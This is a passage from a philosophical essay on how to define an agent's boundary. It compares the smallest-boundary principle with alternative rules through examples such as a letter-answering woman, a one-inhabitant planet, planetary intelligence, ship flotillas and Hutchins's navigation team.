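# Where to draw the boundary of an agent: the smallest-boundary principle and its alternatives

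## Why a definition of agency needs a boundary

An agent is something that acts. The usual examples are people, dogs and bacteria, and philosophers, biologists and computer scientists have long tried to say what agents share that a falling rock lacks. Most of their answers concern what an agent does. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) summarises the typical view of agency as a system's capacity to steer outcomes toward a goal. In artificial intelligence, the textbook definition of an agent is anything one can view as sensing its environment and acting on it. This definition comes from Russell and Norvig, and *Adversarial Attacks to Reward Machine-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) repeats it.

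Neither definition settles which part of the world the agent is. Suppose a woman sits in a room and answers letters that come in under the door, and her replies go out the same way. Something here is clearly acting, but it could be her brain, her whole body, her body together with the pen, the room with everything in it, or the building.

Each of these is a *candidate system* S, meaning any region or set of parts of the world that might be the agent. Choosing an S divides the world in two. This division is a *partition*, the part outside S is the *environment* of S, and the line between the two is the *boundary*. Two candidate systems are *nested* when one lies wholly inside the other, as the woman lies inside the room. Any definition of agency should yield an *agency score* A(S), a number from 0 to 1 for how well S meets that definition (a yes-or-no definition uses only 0 and 1). Somebody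 therefore has to choose S before calculating its score.

Some definitions of agency explicitly require a boundary. Abel and colleagues build on a 2009 definition by Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, which they present as four conditions: a system has agency if it has a boundary that makes it an individual, is the source of its own actions, has goals or norms, and adjusts its behaviour in light of them. The last three conditions depend on the first. For example, whether the woman is the source of a reply depends on whether the friend who dictated half of it by telephone falls inside or outside S. Abel and colleagues borrow Niels Bohr's example of a person wielding a stick. For some activities, but not others, it makes sense to count the stick as part of what the person acts and observes with. They conclude that nearly all agents have many plausible boundaries. A definition can therefore require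 a boundary without specifying how to find it.

### An interface fixed in advance

Formal theories are more exact about nearly everything except the boundary. Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007) gives the best-known measure of machine intelligence. It starts from the informal idea that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The agent and the environment take turns sending each other symbols. The agent sends actions, and the environment sends back perceptions. Each perception consists of an observation and a reward, which is a number for how good the agent's situation is. The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as it can.

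Their example is a guessing game. Someone tosses two 50-cent coins, and before they settle, the player guesses how many will land heads. A correct guess wins both coins. The guesses are the actions, the coins as they land are the observation, and the reward is a dollar or nothing. With fair coins, the best policy is to say "one" every time, which wins half the rounds, whereas "none" or "two" wins a quarter of them. If the coins are biased, a good player will notice after a while and switch.

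To turn performance in single games into a general score, Legg and Hutter add up performance over all of them:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

Here π is the agent, a function that takes the history of everything sent so far and gives a probability for each possible next action. An environment μ is a similar function that gives probabilities for the next observation and reward. E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V is the expected total reward for π in μ. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ on some fixed reference computer, and the factor in front of V halves with every extra bit. An environment that takes ten bits to describe has a weight of 1/1024, so simple environments dominate the sum. Nobody can compute Υ exactly, because K is uncomputable. Legg and Hutter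 offer Υ as a definition, not a practical test.

Υ could serve as an agency score. It lies between 0 and 1, since no environment gives a total reward above 1 and the weights add up to at most 1. To apply it to the letter-writer, one first has to choose S and decide which of the signals crossing its boundary are actions and which are perceptions. That turns S into a function π. Then one computes Υ(π). The mathematics covers only the second step. Legg and Hutter allow π to be anything, and one of their examples is a human pushing buttons on a keyboard, but defining π for that human already places the agent's boundary at the buttons.

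Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from reward, normally takes the boundary between agent and environment as given. *On the Convergence of Bounded Agents* (2023) begins its formal definitions with the interface, a pair consisting of a set of actions and a set of observations, and defines environments only relative to that pair. This is usually fine, since an engineer who has built a robot already knows which signals pass between it and its environment.

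The choice of boundary still matters, as the placement of reward shows. Legg and Hutter put reward in the environment, though they admit that in humans it seems to be internal, like the pain of touching something hot. But if the agent had complete control over its rewards, their framework would become meaningless as a measure of intelligence, because the perfect agent would just give itself the maximum reward forever. They suggest that a more accurate picture would have three parts, with a separate goal system between agent and environment, but they fold the goal system into the environment for convenience.

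Jiang (2019) gives a subtler example in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*. A learning program may process its raw input before using it. We can count this processing as part of the environment, so that the agent receives processed observations, or as part of the agent, so that it receives raw ones. Jiang points out that the optimal value function, which gives how much reward one can still obtain after each action in each situation, will generally differ between the two descriptions. Many existing algorithms run in exactly the same way under both, so the same program doing the same thing can have different optimal values depending on where an observer draws the boundary.

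The same problem arises in research on simple simulated creatures. *When is an action caused from within?* (2019) uses "agent" to mean a set of network nodes that the experimenters chose beforehand. It acknowledges that a more fundamental account would need a way to determine which nodes in a larger set make up the agent.

### Alexei and Emmy

In *Embedded Agency* (2019), Demski and Garrabrant use two characters to show what is lost when an agent is part of the world it acts on. Alexei is playing a video game. He observes the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, so the game is a function from button presses to pixels. He can hold the whole game in his head, and he never has to think about himself because he isn't in it. Emmy is playing real life. The world she wants to change contains her, and she is made of the same pieces as everything else in it. Because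 she is smaller than that world, she cannot store a full model of it.

Alexei is the kind of agent Legg and Hutter describe. Demski and Garrabrant call such agents "dualistic": they sit outside their environment and interact with it at a few fixed points. The first difference they list for an embedded agent like Emmy is that she has no well-defined input and output channels.

Emmy does have eyes and hands, but physically they are matter like any other. Light enters the eye, a signal travels up a nerve, one group of cells affects another, and nothing along the way marks where the environment stops. Biehl (2018), in *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, points out that the laws of physics are the same in a volume of space that contains a human and in one that does not, yet the two visibly differ. For example, he notes that volumes without humans are usually much less dangerous. He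 considers it an open question what makes some volumes agents.

The same problem arises in software. *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?* (2014) considers a simple learning program in which the agent and its simulated world are both lines of code. If the programmer wrote both as one long series of instructions, it may be unclear which lines are the agent. The programmer may have had Alexei in mind, but the program that runs is closer to Emmy.

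*Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) rewrites the measure of intelligence for agents like Emmy, but it still has a boundary problem. In its framework, the environment itself computes the agent. One example is a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that all update by the same rule. The agent starts as a square block of cells whose contents a designer has written, and its goal might be to keep some pattern within the block (its "heart") intact when stray patterns arrive from outside. The boundary is sharp at first because the designer drew it, but Orseau and Ring warn that it "may quickly blur or disappear", and that the agent may drift away from its original cells altogether. Their formula still has a symbol for the agent at later times, but they describe it as a window onto whatever part of the environment the goal is about. The initial boundary therefore comes from the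 designer and the later window from the goal, rather than from the grid itself.

### Upward inheritance

So far we have many candidate systems and no rule for choosing among them. For a large class of definitions, we can't solve this by computing the agency score A(S) for every system S and counting the high scorers as agents. To see why, let X be the outcome that every letter gets a sensible reply by evening.

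1. The woman reliably brings about X.
2. The room that contains the woman also reliably brings about X.
3. So a definition that looks only at outcomes accepts both.

The problem of *upward inheritance* is that a system containing an agent tends to meet the same definition of agency as the agent. If someone in a room answers letters, the room also counts as answering letters, as do the building and the street.

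Suppose the room passes everything through unaltered, so that each signal reaching the door reaches the woman and each of her responses leaves by the door. Then the room and the woman are the same function π, and they receive the same score Υ on the Legg–Hutter measure, because Υ depends only on π. Legg and Hutter present it as a strength that the measure does not depend on inner workings. They take the same position on John Searle's thought experiment, in which he sits in a room following rules for manipulating Chinese symbols he does not understand, and produces answers that seem from outside to come from a Chinese speaker. Legg and Hutter respond that understanding is of no practical concern so long as "the system as a whole" performs well. That is a fair response if the aim is to build powerful machines, but it means that the score belongs to the room with Searle in it.

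A larger system usually inherits the agency of an agent inside it, but not always. If someone else in the room burns half the woman's replies, the room sends only half of the answers she reliably writes. If the only opening is a slot for paper, the room has fewer ways of acting than she has, and its score may drop. The whole world has no environment to exchange signals with, so a measure like Υ does not apply to it. Even with these exceptions, inheritance remains a problem. If the room also contains ten pieces of harmless furniture, the woman can be grouped with any selection of them, including none, which makes 1,024 candidate systems that all get the letters answered.

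Whether this is a defect depends on what the definition is for. Flint's *The ground of optimization* deliberately treats the optimizer and the thing it works on as a single system. But anyone who wants to hold an agent responsible, ask what it wants, or count it in a moral calculation needs a definition that doesn't count 1,024 agents in one room.

### Whether, where and how many

Discussions of agency often conflate whether an agent is present, where it ends, and how many agents there are, though these questions can have separate answers.

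The letters are good evidence that an agent is present, and a person in the corridor can know this without knowing whether the room contains a woman, a machine or a committee. A rock, by contrast, has a clear boundary but no agency to speak of. The letters don't show how many agents there are. If the letter-writer had a sister with the same handwriting and opinions, and the two took turns writing, the replies would look the same. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a set of notes on reinforcement learning, gives the more realistic example of a complicated robot, which may have many agents operating inside it, each with its own boundary.

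Upward inheritance has little effect on the first question, whether there is an agent. If the room passes the test only because the woman does, there is still an agent in the room. But a test that accepts every larger system can't be used to answer where the agent is, and it gives an absurd answer to how many agents there are.

The three do interact. Demski and Garrabrant describe two robots that run the same source code and have had the same experiences. Whether one robot should choose as though its decision controls both depends, they write, on how one draws the boundary around "yourself". There are two agents if the boundary is drawn around each body, but there may be only one if it is drawn around the shared computation. Orseau and Ring list "Who is the agent?" and "What is an agent?" as different questions. The first is about which part of the computation gives the agent its identity,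 and the second is about where its boundary lies. They add that what it means for an agent to live or die depends on both. Identifying an agent over time is harder still. Biehl notes that many methods for picking out structures in a cellular automaton work one moment at a time, so when two similar structures collide, these methods can't determine which of them, if either, emerged from the collision.

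Abel and colleagues conclude that any measurement of agency is relative to a "reference frame", a set of prior commitments that includes the boundary, and that these commitments are arbitrary. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that this makes agency a property of perspective rather than an objective feature of a system.

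Having to choose a boundary does not seem to make agency less objective. We can't say how much something weighs until we specify the thing, but its weight is still an objective fact. Similarly, A(S) can be a fact about S even though somebody had to pick S. Abel and colleagues also argue that what counts as having a goal is up to the observer. For example, a broken thermostat stuck at 20 degrees could be said to have the goal of setting the room to 20 degrees. That argument concerns which definition A to adopt, and it would remain even if everyone agreed on S.

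The comparison with weight gives no reason to single out one S among the many that score well. Choosing one requires a rule, and Abel and colleagues say it is unclear which rules are defensible, though they suggest predictive or explanatory power as one basis. A simpler rule is the smallest-boundary principle, which identifies an intelligent entity with the smallest boundary that contains it.

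## The smallest-boundary principle and the inhabited planet

Taken literally, the smallest-boundary principle is nearly empty. The smallest boundary that contains a woman is her outline, and we must already have picked her out to trace it. The principle helps us draw a boundary only if we can specify in some other way what the boundary must contain. We could use a definition of agency or an intelligent performance, and these lead to different rules.

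Suppose we start from a definition. We set a threshold θ, the agency score a system must reach to count as meeting the definition. Under the *minimal-agent rule*, S is an agent if

$$A(S) \ge \theta \quad \text{and} \quad A(T) < \theta \ \text{ for every proper part } T \text{ of } S.$$

A proper part of S is any part other than S itself. So an agent is something that meets the definition and has no proper part that also meets it.

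We could instead start from a performance, such as replying sensibly to a letter. Under the *smallest-container rule*, the agent is the smallest system sufficient to produce that performance.

These rules can give different boundaries. Suppose the woman in the letter room receives a letter in French, which she can read only with a dictionary. She answers plenty of English letters without one, so she reaches the threshold by herself, and the minimal-agent rule picks out the woman alone. But she can't answer the French letter by herself, so the smallest-container rule picks out the woman plus the dictionary. When the next English letter arrives, the smallest-container rule picks out the woman alone again.

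The minimal-agent rule compares a system only with its own parts, so it allows any number of agents as long as none contains another. The smallest-container rule requires comparing the sizes of separate systems. If two people in the room could each have written the reply, the rule, taken literally, implies that the smaller one is the agent.

*Agent Ontology*, an online essay that tries to derive the features of agents from physical constraints, uses "smallest" in another way. It considers feedback loops, in which a system affects its surroundings and they affect it back. A bottleneck is the surface across a channel that lets the least information through. The essay defines an agent as a finite, connected region whose boundary has the smallest area among the loop's bottlenecks. A small surface at a narrow point can enclose a large system. In the letter room, the narrowest point between the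 woman and her correspondents is probably the gap under the door, so this definition seems to make the room the agent.

### Why the smallest container needs an agent to start from

The word "sufficient" causes a problem for the smallest-container rule. Strictly speaking, the woman isn't sufficient for any letter, because she needs air to breathe and a floor to sit on. If we include everything she needs, the smallest sufficient system is a large piece of the planet. If we leave out the air as a background condition, we need a reason to treat the air as background but not the woman. The natural reason is that she is the agent and the air is part of her environment, but this assumes the boundary that the rule was supposed to help us find.

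Barack and Jaegle ran into this problem with a similar rule in *Extended Intelligence* (2022). They define intelligence as a disposition to perform tasks successfully, and they ask how to identify the system that has a given disposition. Their simplest example is a circuit made of a battery, a copper wire and a bulb socket, which lights a bulb when someone screws one in. None of the circuit's six proper parts (three single components and three pairs) would light a bulb, so the disposition belongs to all three components together. In general, they suggest testing candidate systems and choosing the one with the fewest parts that still has the disposition.

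Barack and Jaegle then raise an objection to their own method. A plant needs carbon dioxide to exercise its disposition to produce oxygen, but the carbon dioxide in the air isn't part of the plant. Taking the minimal system therefore won't separate a system's parts from the outside things it depends on. To fix this, they add the condition that something belongs to the intelligent system only if it isn't present across all types of task. A man needs oxygen to find his way around Manhattan, but he also needs it to play tennis and do arithmetic, so they exclude the oxygen. They include a notebook full of directions because it helps with navigation in particular.

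But the man is also present in all of his tasks, so the condition seems to exclude him as well. Barack and Jaegle notice this and reply that the question only arises once we have an agent in mind: "For better or worse, we presuppose the agent." That suits their purpose, which is to work out how much of the surroundings to add to an agent they have already identified, but it doesn't help anyone trying to find the agent.

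The choice of performance can also determine the answer in advance. If the performance is a reply coming out under the door, we may well settle on the room, whereas if it is a pen moving sensibly across paper, we will settle on something closer to the woman and the pen. The minimal-agent rule avoids this problem by applying the same definition to every candidate, though somebody still has to supply the definition and the threshold.

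### A planet with one inhabitant

Imagine a planet with one inhabitant, who lives on an island. She fishes, mends her roof and stores water for the dry season. Here are some invented agency scores for the planet and its parts, with θ set at 0.5.

| Candidate system | Invented score | Reaches θ? | Agent under the minimal-agent rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planet | 0.90 | Yes | No, because it contains the island |
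| Island | 0.90 | Yes | No, because it contains the person |
| Person | 0.88 | Yes | Yes |
| Any region without the person | 0 | No | No |

The island scores slightly higher than the person because it includes her boat, net and water tank, and she does better with them. The rest of the planet adds nothing to the score. I treat the person as a single unit, so this example doesn't settle whether the boundary should shrink further, to something inside her body.

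If we counted everything that reaches the threshold, upward inheritance would give us countless agents. If we took the highest score instead, the planet and the island would tie, with the woman 0.02 behind. Under the minimal-agent rule, the woman is the only agent, which is the answer most people would give.

That answer depends on the threshold θ. If we raise θ slightly, to 0.89, the woman no longer reaches it, and the agent is some region that does, perhaps the woman together with her net and boat. If we raise it to 0.95, the planet has no agents. The rule is therefore only as well justified as our choice of threshold.

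Other restrictions on what counts as an agent exclude less than one might hope. Biehl requires an agent to be part of a larger system, so an agent can't be everything that exists. This excludes the planet only if the planet is the whole world. A planet with a sun meets the requirement, and the island meets it in either case.

Looking at inner workings instead of outcomes doesn't solve the problem either. *Agent*, a web page by researchers studying what makes AI systems potentially dangerous, lists five components of an agent: a boundary, channels for input and output, a model of the world, a representation of values, and a mechanism that chooses actions based on the model and the values. The island's shoreline is a boundary, and the island contains a world model, values and a planner because the woman has all of these. The island would even partly meet a stricter requirement that the planner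 control what crosses the island's own boundary, since she decides which fish come ashore and what rubbish goes into the sea.

The smallest-container rule gives different answers for different performances. Even if we ignore air and gravity, the smallest system that can supply drinking water through the dry season is the woman plus her tank, and the smallest that can catch fish offshore is the woman plus her boat and net. She is part of both systems, but the rule doesn't identify her as the agent behind both performances.

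### Two inhabitants who disagree

Now suppose the woman, Marta, gets a neighbour called Joss. Marta wants the valley flooded so she can farm fish in it, but Joss wants it dry so he can grow barley. Every morning Marta closes the sluice gate, and every evening Joss opens it again.

Suppose Marta and Joss each score 0.88, since their quarrel makes neither less capable. The island as a whole now scores only 0.30, because the water level rises and falls without approaching any goal. (These scores are invented too.) The minimal-agent rule returns two agents, Marta and Joss. It rejects the pair because the pair contains Marta, who passes alone. The rule would return the same two agents even under a definition that gave the island 0.95.

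Cases like this best support the smallest-boundary principle. Marta and Joss can each say what they want done with the valley, but there is no sensible answer to what the island wants. Choosing the largest passing system would work badly here. If the island scored 0.95, that rule would merge two opponents into one agent. If the island scored 0.30, it would select odd systems such as "the planet except Joss" and "the planet except Marta", which overlap almost entirely.

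The smallest-container rule again needs a performance to apply to. If the performance is that the valley is full at noon, the rule picks out Marta with the sluice gate, and if it is that the valley is empty at dawn, it picks out Joss with the gate. But suppose somebody chooses the whole daily cycle of filling and draining. Marta could work the gate twice a day but never would, so the smallest system that will actually produce the cycle includes both her and Joss. Neither of them wants the cycle, though it might suit the reeds at the edge of the valley, and a visitor might admire it as clever irrigation. The rule can't show that the visitor is mistaken, because it applies only after somebody has judged the performance intelligent.

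### Does counting the planet count her twice?

One argument for the principle is that treating anything larger as an agent counts the same agency twice. If every agent on the planet gets a vote, the lone inhabitant should get one, and the island she stands on should not get another.

That is right about the island, but it isn't a reason to choose the smallest system. With one inhabitant, we could also avoid counting twice by keeping the planet and discarding everything inside it. We need Marta and Joss to see why that would be a bad policy.

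How we use the count also matters. A household of four contains four people and one household, and it would be a mistake to add these together and conclude that five people live there. *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?* treats the boundaries of agents as lines we draw around relatively connected and stable parts, and it allows that the bigger program containing a learning agent "may also matter in its own right". If it does, counting both the program and the agent isn't double counting.

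So the worry about double counting supports a weaker rule than the minimal-agent rule. We shouldn't credit a larger system with agency that it has only because of an agent inside it. This weaker rule leaves open whether the larger system also has agency of its own.

### Does the inner system explain the outer one's success?

A second argument is that the person explains whatever the planet achieves. The invented scores seem to support this. The island's score falls from 0.90 to 0 if we remove the woman, but only to 0.88 if we remove everything except her, including the boat and the net.

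Explanations aren't always this one-sided. A commenter on *Optimization at a Distance*, a LessWrong post, imagines a human who presses buttons according to a rock's internal state. The commenter thinks it would be weird to say that the rock and the human together are optimizing, since the human is clearly the optimizer, but that drawing the boundary around the human alone also seems wrong, because the human is using the rock. I think the case is confusing because it raises two questions. The human explains why any buttons get pressed, and the rock explains which ones. If the rock's state happened to encode the right answers, most of the success would be due to the rock, even though nobody would call it an agent.

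The argument also has a problem with smaller boundaries. The woman's nerve cells explain her success at fishing, but we still consider her an agent. The argument must therefore be that a system loses its agency when another agent inside it, and not just any part, explains what it does.

Even this narrower claim only covers cases in which the inner agent explains most of the outer system's success. Watson (2023) describes cases in which it might not, where a system gives up short-term gains for long-term ones. He suggests that this ability can belong to the whole when it depends on knowledge that is spread across the system and that the system acquired by changing how its parts relate to one another. Watson accepts that the behaviour of the whole depends on that of the parts, but he still thinks that cells and organisms can be "more agential than their parts" in a quantifiable sense.

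Suppose an island full of people scores 0.95 because of how they work together, and the most capable of them scores 0.55 alone. The argument from explanation gives no reason to exclude the island, because no single inhabitant accounts for its score. The minimal-agent rule still excludes it, because the rule depends only on whether some part reaches the threshold, not on how much of the larger system's success that part explains.

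### Does the ability travel?

The third argument is that the agency seems to move with the woman. If we take her to a similar planet, that planet's score rises to about 0.90 and her old planet's drops to 0. Moving the island without her has no such effect. This suggests that the agency was hers even before the move.

*Agent* uses this idea when it describes an agent as something that would strongly optimize the world if placed in any of a wide variety of environments. The page also explains that this takes more than luck, because a sequence of actions that works in one environment may do harm in another. Something that succeeds in many environments must therefore use information about which one it is in, which requires some kind of model of its surroundings. The woman, unlike the boat, would learn where the fish are on the new planet.

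The test has limits, though. *Optimizer*, a companion page, points out that a region that is an optimizer may stop being one if its location or surroundings change. It suggests measuring an optimizer's robustness by how much its environment can change before it fails. By that measure the woman is fairly robust, but on an airless planet she would die within minutes.

Barack and Jaegle go further and argue that abilities often don't carry over to other environments at all. They describe three men with Alzheimer's disease, adapting a well-known example by the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers. Otto has to get from his hotel in Manhattan to the Metropolitan Museum. He makes wrong turns and doubles back, but he arrives eventually because the streets form a regular grid. Notto makes the same trip with a notebook of directions and does much better. Wotto has lost his phone on a hike in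 the woods. He can't find his car and can only wander at random.

Otto and Wotto have the same impairment and no aids, so the difference must lie in their surroundings. Barack and Jaegle conclude that Otto-in-Manhattan can navigate but Otto alone can't. They call a system like Otto-in-Manhattan an "agent-in-context" and hold that intelligence belongs to such systems, never to the agent alone.

Their argument uses the idea of a fink, something that stops a disposition from showing itself, such as a second wire that short-circuits the first whenever someone connects a battery. They argue that nothing can be its own fink. So if we credit a system with an ability and the system fails by itself to exercise it, either it lacks the ability or we have picked out the wrong system. Every agent fails at its tasks without suitable surroundings, so every agent alone fails this test.

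I think this sets too strict a standard for having a disposition. A match won't light without oxygen, but we still call the match flammable, not the match plus the air. The plant and its carbon dioxide raise the same difficulty, which Barack and Jaegle themselves call profound. Otto's grid shows that we can't measure someone's ability in one place and assume it will be the same everywhere. But Otto contributes something too, since a rock in Manhattan will never reach the museum. Barack and Jaegle also say that without his cognitive problems, Wotto could learn to find his way through the woods from a bent twig or the angle of the sun. The ability that a healthy person carries from place to place is largely the ability to learn a new one, which is a good reason to draw a boundary around the person.

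The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Barack and Jaegle also treat the agent as a small system, at minimum a policy for choosing actions together with the apparatus that carries it out. They draw a larger boundary only around the bearer of intelligence, and they say they don't mind if someone prefers to call that larger system the agent. The phrase "intelligent entity" in the smallest-boundary principle conflates the agent with the bearer of intelligence. The principle is more plausible for agents than for whatever has the ability to perform a task.

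### When a planet is more than a container

The planet in the example so far has been easy to rule out as an agent, since all it does is contain a woman. *Intelligence as a planetary scale process* (Frank, Grinspoon and Walker, 2022) describes a planet that does more. The paper comes from astrobiology, the study of life in the universe, and suggests that intelligence may be something that happens to a planet instead of merely on it. A planet is intelligent in this sense if it acquires and applies collective knowledge at a planetary scale, and if this knowledge becomes part of how its air, oceans, rocks, living things and other linked systems work.

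They propose five properties that such a planet should have:

1. Emergence: the planet as a whole has properties that no one could predict from its parts alone.
2. Networks: chemical, physical and biological processes connect with one another across the planet.
3. Semantic information: some of what flows through these networks has meaning for the system that uses it, as a trail of sugar does for a bacterium that swims along it.
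4. Complex adaptation: semi-independent agents interact to produce large patterns, which then change how the agents behave.
5. Autopoiesis, or self-production: the processes on the planet keep regenerating one another, so that the whole maintains itself.

Oxygen illustrates the third property. A lifeless planet could have plenty of oxygen, and the amount could rise and fall through ordinary chemistry. Frank and colleagues argue that on a living planet, a change in oxygen can also act as a signal that triggers a response from living things. In one feedback they mention, methane-producing microbes keep oxygen below 30 per cent.

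Frank and colleagues apply the five properties to the history of the Earth. Early life was too sparse to have much effect on the planet. Later, bacteria filled the air with oxygen, and life came to regulate much of its own environment. Humans then added what Frank and colleagues call a technosphere, the combined activity of technology across the planet. They rank the present Earth as less intelligent than the Earth with a mature biosphere and no technology, because industrial civilisation is damaging the conditions it depends on and so fails at self-maintenance. They hope for a mature technosphere that would deliberately sustain itself and the biosphere.

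Frank and colleagues are also strict about inherited intelligence. Countries responded to a global threat together when they agreed to stop using the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Frank and colleagues call this only a "nascent" example because individuals and governments still made the decisions locally. They add that a benevolent dictator who ran the whole planet wisely would arguably not make it a planetary intelligence either, because the control would be local.

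The planet with one inhabitant therefore also fails Frank and colleagues' test, because it does clever things only because a clever person lives on it. They would agree with the smallest-boundary principle about that planet but would reject the principle for a planet whose knowledge and control are spread across the whole.

The minimal-agent rule can't make this distinction. Consider a planet of microbes, and suppose its biosphere scores 0.6 while nothing smaller reaches 0.5. The rule accepts the biosphere as an agent. Over many millions of years, some of the microbes evolve into animals that each score 0.88, and the regulation of the air comes to depend on these animals. The biosphere now contains agents, so the rule rejects it. The biosphere without the animals no longer regulates anything, so that fails too. The planet has lost its agency because some of its parts became cleverer, even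 if it now regulates its air better than before. (A visiting astronaut wouldn't have this effect, since the biosphere minus the astronaut would still qualify.)

The smallest-boundary principle handles this planet better. If the performance is keeping oxygen within a certain range, and nothing smaller than the biosphere can do it, then the boundary goes around the whole biosphere. It stays there however clever the animals become, provided that no smaller group can regulate the oxygen instead. But we again have to decide beforehand that regulating oxygen is an intelligent performance, and many scientists would dispute that.

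The idea that life regulates the planet goes back to the Gaia hypothesis, which James Lovelock proposed and developed with Lynn Margulis. Frank and colleagues report that some critics thought it brought purpose into evolution, and others argued that natural selection couldn't produce such regulation. More recent work proposes ways in which selection might favour it, but it is still unclear whether the feedbacks fully regulate the planet. Margulis described Gaia as "Less a single live entity than a huge set of interacting ecosystems". Frank and colleagues offer no way to calculate a score for a planet. Their comparison of the stages is schematic, and they call some of their examples highly speculative.

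Marta and Joss's valley suggests a further problem with the criteria. The daily cycle of flooding and draining emerges from what the two of them do, and neither would produce it alone. The water level is a signal to both of them, and the cycle affects how they spend their days. On a small scale, the valley seems to have the first four properties on the list, but it has no goal of its own, and nobody would call it intelligent. The test therefore depends mostly on self-maintenance, a criterion that Frank and colleagues think the present Earth does not meet.

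They make a good case that a planet could be more than a container for its inhabitants, but a much weaker case that any planet has been. The possibility alone counts against the minimal-agent rule as a definition. If such a planet's inhabitants were agents and it couldn't do without them, the rule would exclude the planet however well it met the five criteria. Smaller groups, such as a flotilla of boats, raise the same difficulty and are easier to examine.

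## The flotilla and other groups

Ten small ships have to pass through a narrow strait at night, in single file, without hitting the rocks or each other. Someone watching from the cliffs sees a line of lights moving steadily through the gap, and may well think that something intelligent is guiding them. What that is depends on who steers the ships, and there are at least four possibilities. The threshold θ is still 0.5, and anyone who can sail a ship reaches it.

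### Four ways to steer ten ships

In the simplest flotilla, ten ships each have one captain aboard, and each captain is bound for a different port. The ships form a line because each captain watches the lights ahead and slows down when they get close, to avoid a collision. Under the minimal-agent rule, there are ten agents, and the boundary goes around each captain instead of each ship, for the same reason that it went around the woman instead of her island. The rule excludes the flotilla, which seems right, because the flotilla isn't trying to reach any port.

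Suppose the flotilla now has an admiral on the leading ship. She wants to blockade a harbour beyond the strait, and she signals to the captains by lamp when to go and in what order. They obey her, but they steer their own ships. The minimal-agent rule gives a count of eleven agents, since a captain under orders still has to find his own way around a sandbank. The count would be the same if the admiral were a passenger whom everyone ignored, so it misses the main fact about this fleet, which is that it has a single plan.

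Another flotilla has no one aboard. A controller in an office on shore watches through the ships' cameras and moves every rudder by radio. He is the only agent, and we will never find him by starting with a boundary around the ships and shrinking it, because he is outside it. In *Spacetimes with Semantics (II)*, Burgess (2018) calls a thing autonomous if it holds its intentions within itself and subordinate if it depends on a source of agency elsewhere. The crewless ships are purely subordinate. Burgess adds that autonomy and subordination become intertwined at larger scales. The admiral's captains, for example, are subordinate regarding the harbour but autonomous regarding the sandbank.

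The controller also shows that a boundary may have to come in pieces. It takes the controller, his radio and ten hulls to get the ships through the strait, and a single line around all of them would enclose miles of sea. "Smallest" must then refer to the total size of the pieces, not to the region they span. (*Agent Ontology*, which requires an agent to be a connected region, seems to rule this out.)

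The last example is a flotilla of ten crewless ships with no controller. Each ship's computer holds a tenth of the chart, and the ships can work out a safe course only by combining all ten parts. If one ship loses contact, all of them drift. Suppose a single ship scores 0.05, any nine ships score 0.10, and all ten together score 0.85. Both rules now pick the whole flotilla. The smallest-boundary principle picks it, even though it is the largest candidate, because no smaller group scores high enough.

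The table sets the minimal-agent rule's answers beside those of the smallest-container rule for two performances.

| Who steers | Minimal-agent rule | Smallest container for choosing the order of passage | Smallest container for moving all ten ships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten independent captains | The ten captains | The ten captains | The captains and their ships |
| Ten captains under an admiral | The captains and the admiral | The admiral | The admiral, the captains and their ships |
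| One controller on shore | The controller | The controller | The controller, his radio and the ships |
| Ten ships sharing control | The flotilla | The flotilla | The flotilla |

The last column includes the whole group in every row because moving ten ships involves all ten, so it doesn't show who is in charge. Choosing the order is more informative, but only because it is already the kind of thing that someone in charge does. Even then, the independent captains together produce an order that none of them chose.

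The flotilla with shared control counts as an agent only as long as its design is fragile. A sensible engineer would copy parts of the chart so that the loss of a ship or two didn't matter. Suppose any seven of the ten ships can now find the course, but no six can. The number of ways to choose seven ships from ten is

$$\binom{10}{7} = 120,$$

and each choice gives a system that reaches the threshold and has no proper part that does. The minimal-agent rule therefore returns 120 overlapping agents, and it excludes the flotilla because the flotilla contains them. The smallest-container rule returns a 120-way tie. Even one spare causes trouble, since eleven ships of which any ten suffice make eleven agents. On the planet of microbes, the biosphere lost its status because some of its parts became cleverer. Here no ship has become cleverer, and the flotilla has only become harder to stop.

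### Fixing a position at sea

Real navigation also involves shared work and spare capacity. In *Cognition in the Wild*, Hutchins (1995) reports a study he made aboard a US Navy ship while he was a civilian scientist in a Navy laboratory. He set out to learn how individuals think in their natural surroundings, and realised only after his first period at sea how much of the thinking the sailors did together.

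What interested him was how they worked out where the ship was. A bearing is the direction from the ship to a landmark such as a lighthouse. One bearing puts the ship somewhere on a line on the chart, and a second line crosses the first at a point. Seifert and Hutchins, in *Learning from Error*, describe who does what, and *Cognition in the Wild* takes the instruments in the order in which the information reaches them:

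1. Bearing observers look at landmarks through a telescopic sight, the alidade, and read off three digits.
2. The digits go over a phone circuit and into a written log.
3. The plotter sets each bearing on a hoey, which is a protractor with one arm, and draws a line on the chart.
4. Three lines form a small triangle, which gives the ship's position.
5. On some ships, an evaluator who does none of the calculation monitors the others and checks that the result fits the world outside.

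*Career Trajectory Through Different Roles*, a summary of Hutchins's study, describes a navigation team of up to ten people in four connected areas of the bridge. For most of a voyage, though, one person does the whole job, and Hutchins says this can go on for weeks or months on a long passage. A team takes over when the ship enters or leaves port, because the work may then be too much for one person. The smallest container for the same performance is therefore one navigator with instruments in the open ocean, and a whole team near the harbour. Under the minimal-agent rule, the agents are individual sailors in both places.

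Hutchins places the computation in the team for two reasons. First, he thinks of computation as passing a representation from one medium to another, so he can describe what happens in a sailor's head, on the phone and on the chart in the same terms. Second, no one person carries out the whole computation that takes a bearing from the lighthouse to the pencil line. The observer needn't even think of the three digits as a direction, because the plotter recovers the direction from them.

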